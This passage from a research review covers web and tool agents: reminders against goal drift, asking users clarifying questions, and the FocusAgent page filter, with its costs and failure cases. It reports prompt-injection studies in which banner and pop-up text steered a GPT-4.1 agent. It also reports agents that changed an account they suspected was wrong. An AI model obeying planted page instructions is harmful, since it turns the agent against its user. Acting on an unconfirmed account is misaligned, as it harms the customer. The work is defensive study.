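The wording of the reminder also matters. Arike and colleagues nearly eliminated drift under pressure by using a stronger prompt that ruled out the competing goal. But when Menon and colleagues had models continue a run in which another agent had already drifted, a more explicit prompt helped some model families much more than others. The harness also has to update the reminder whenever the user changes the request, or the agent will keep returning to an instruction that no longer applies.

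If the criteria still don't separate the options, the agent can ask the user. Rotating the order of the options can help detect such ties, since a winner that changes with the order suggests that the model has no firm preference. No study described here tested using such changes to decide when to ask. The agent also needs to ask a question whose answer can settle the matter. In Zhao and colleagues' retail test, two of the newest models changed an account 14 times after pointing out that it might be the wrong one. None of these changes followed an answer that identified the right customer, and ten followed an answer that couldn't have identified the customer. Asking "Would you accept a slower project that saves more lives?" would help the council's agent more than asking "Do you want the safest option?"

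### A filter is another ranker

Developers can also place a filter between the agent and what it reads. *FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) presents one for agents that use websites. At each step, the harness numbers the lines of a text version of the page. A smaller model reads these lines with the user's goal and lists the ones worth keeping. The agent sees only those lines, with markers showing how many the filter removed.

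On 330 routine office tasks, a filter run by GPT-5-mini removed 61% of the text. The agent, built on GPT-4.1, succeeded on 53.2% of tasks with the filter and 53.6% when it read the full pages. The filter reduced the total cost from $55.60 to $38.10. However, with GPT-4.1-mini as the filter, the average step took 10.1 seconds instead of 2.5.

The filter was also good at removing hostile text. When a banner on the page contained instructions to visit another site, GPT-4.1 obeyed in 32.4% of tasks. A warning in the prompt left the figure at 32.1%, while the warning and the filter together cut it to 0.9%. The filter also reduced successful pop-up attacks from 90.4% to 1.0%, but the agent completed only 2% of its tasks. The hostile text was inside the button that closed the pop-up, so the filter hid the button and the pop-up kept blocking the page.

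Similar failures occurred on ordinary pages. In one task, the agent had to order an iPad, but the filter removed the "Preview" button that opened the colour and storage options. Of the agent's 15 actions, 11 were repeats. In four other tasks, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could read the answer from a chart in one step when it had the full page. When the filter removed the chart's values, the agent used all 15 steps without finding them. It could see that lines were missing but had no indication that they held the answer.

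Small changes to the filter's instructions had large effects. On 114 tasks on a discussion site, the agent succeeded 52.6% of the time when Kerboua and colleagues instructed the filter to keep any line of doubtful relevance, and 39.5% when they gave no guidance on such lines. A filter for the council's agent could also remove too much. If its version of the goal mentions speeding, it might remove the one table that compares cameras with junctions along with the advertisements.

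The researchers found the missing button and chart values by running the same tasks with and without the filter, then examining those that the agent solved only with the full page. On the office tasks, a filter run by GPT-4.1-mini had lowered the success rate by only about two points, so the overall rate barely revealed these failures. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, 15 tasks were solved only with the full page, and in 12 of them the agent ran out of steps with the filter on.
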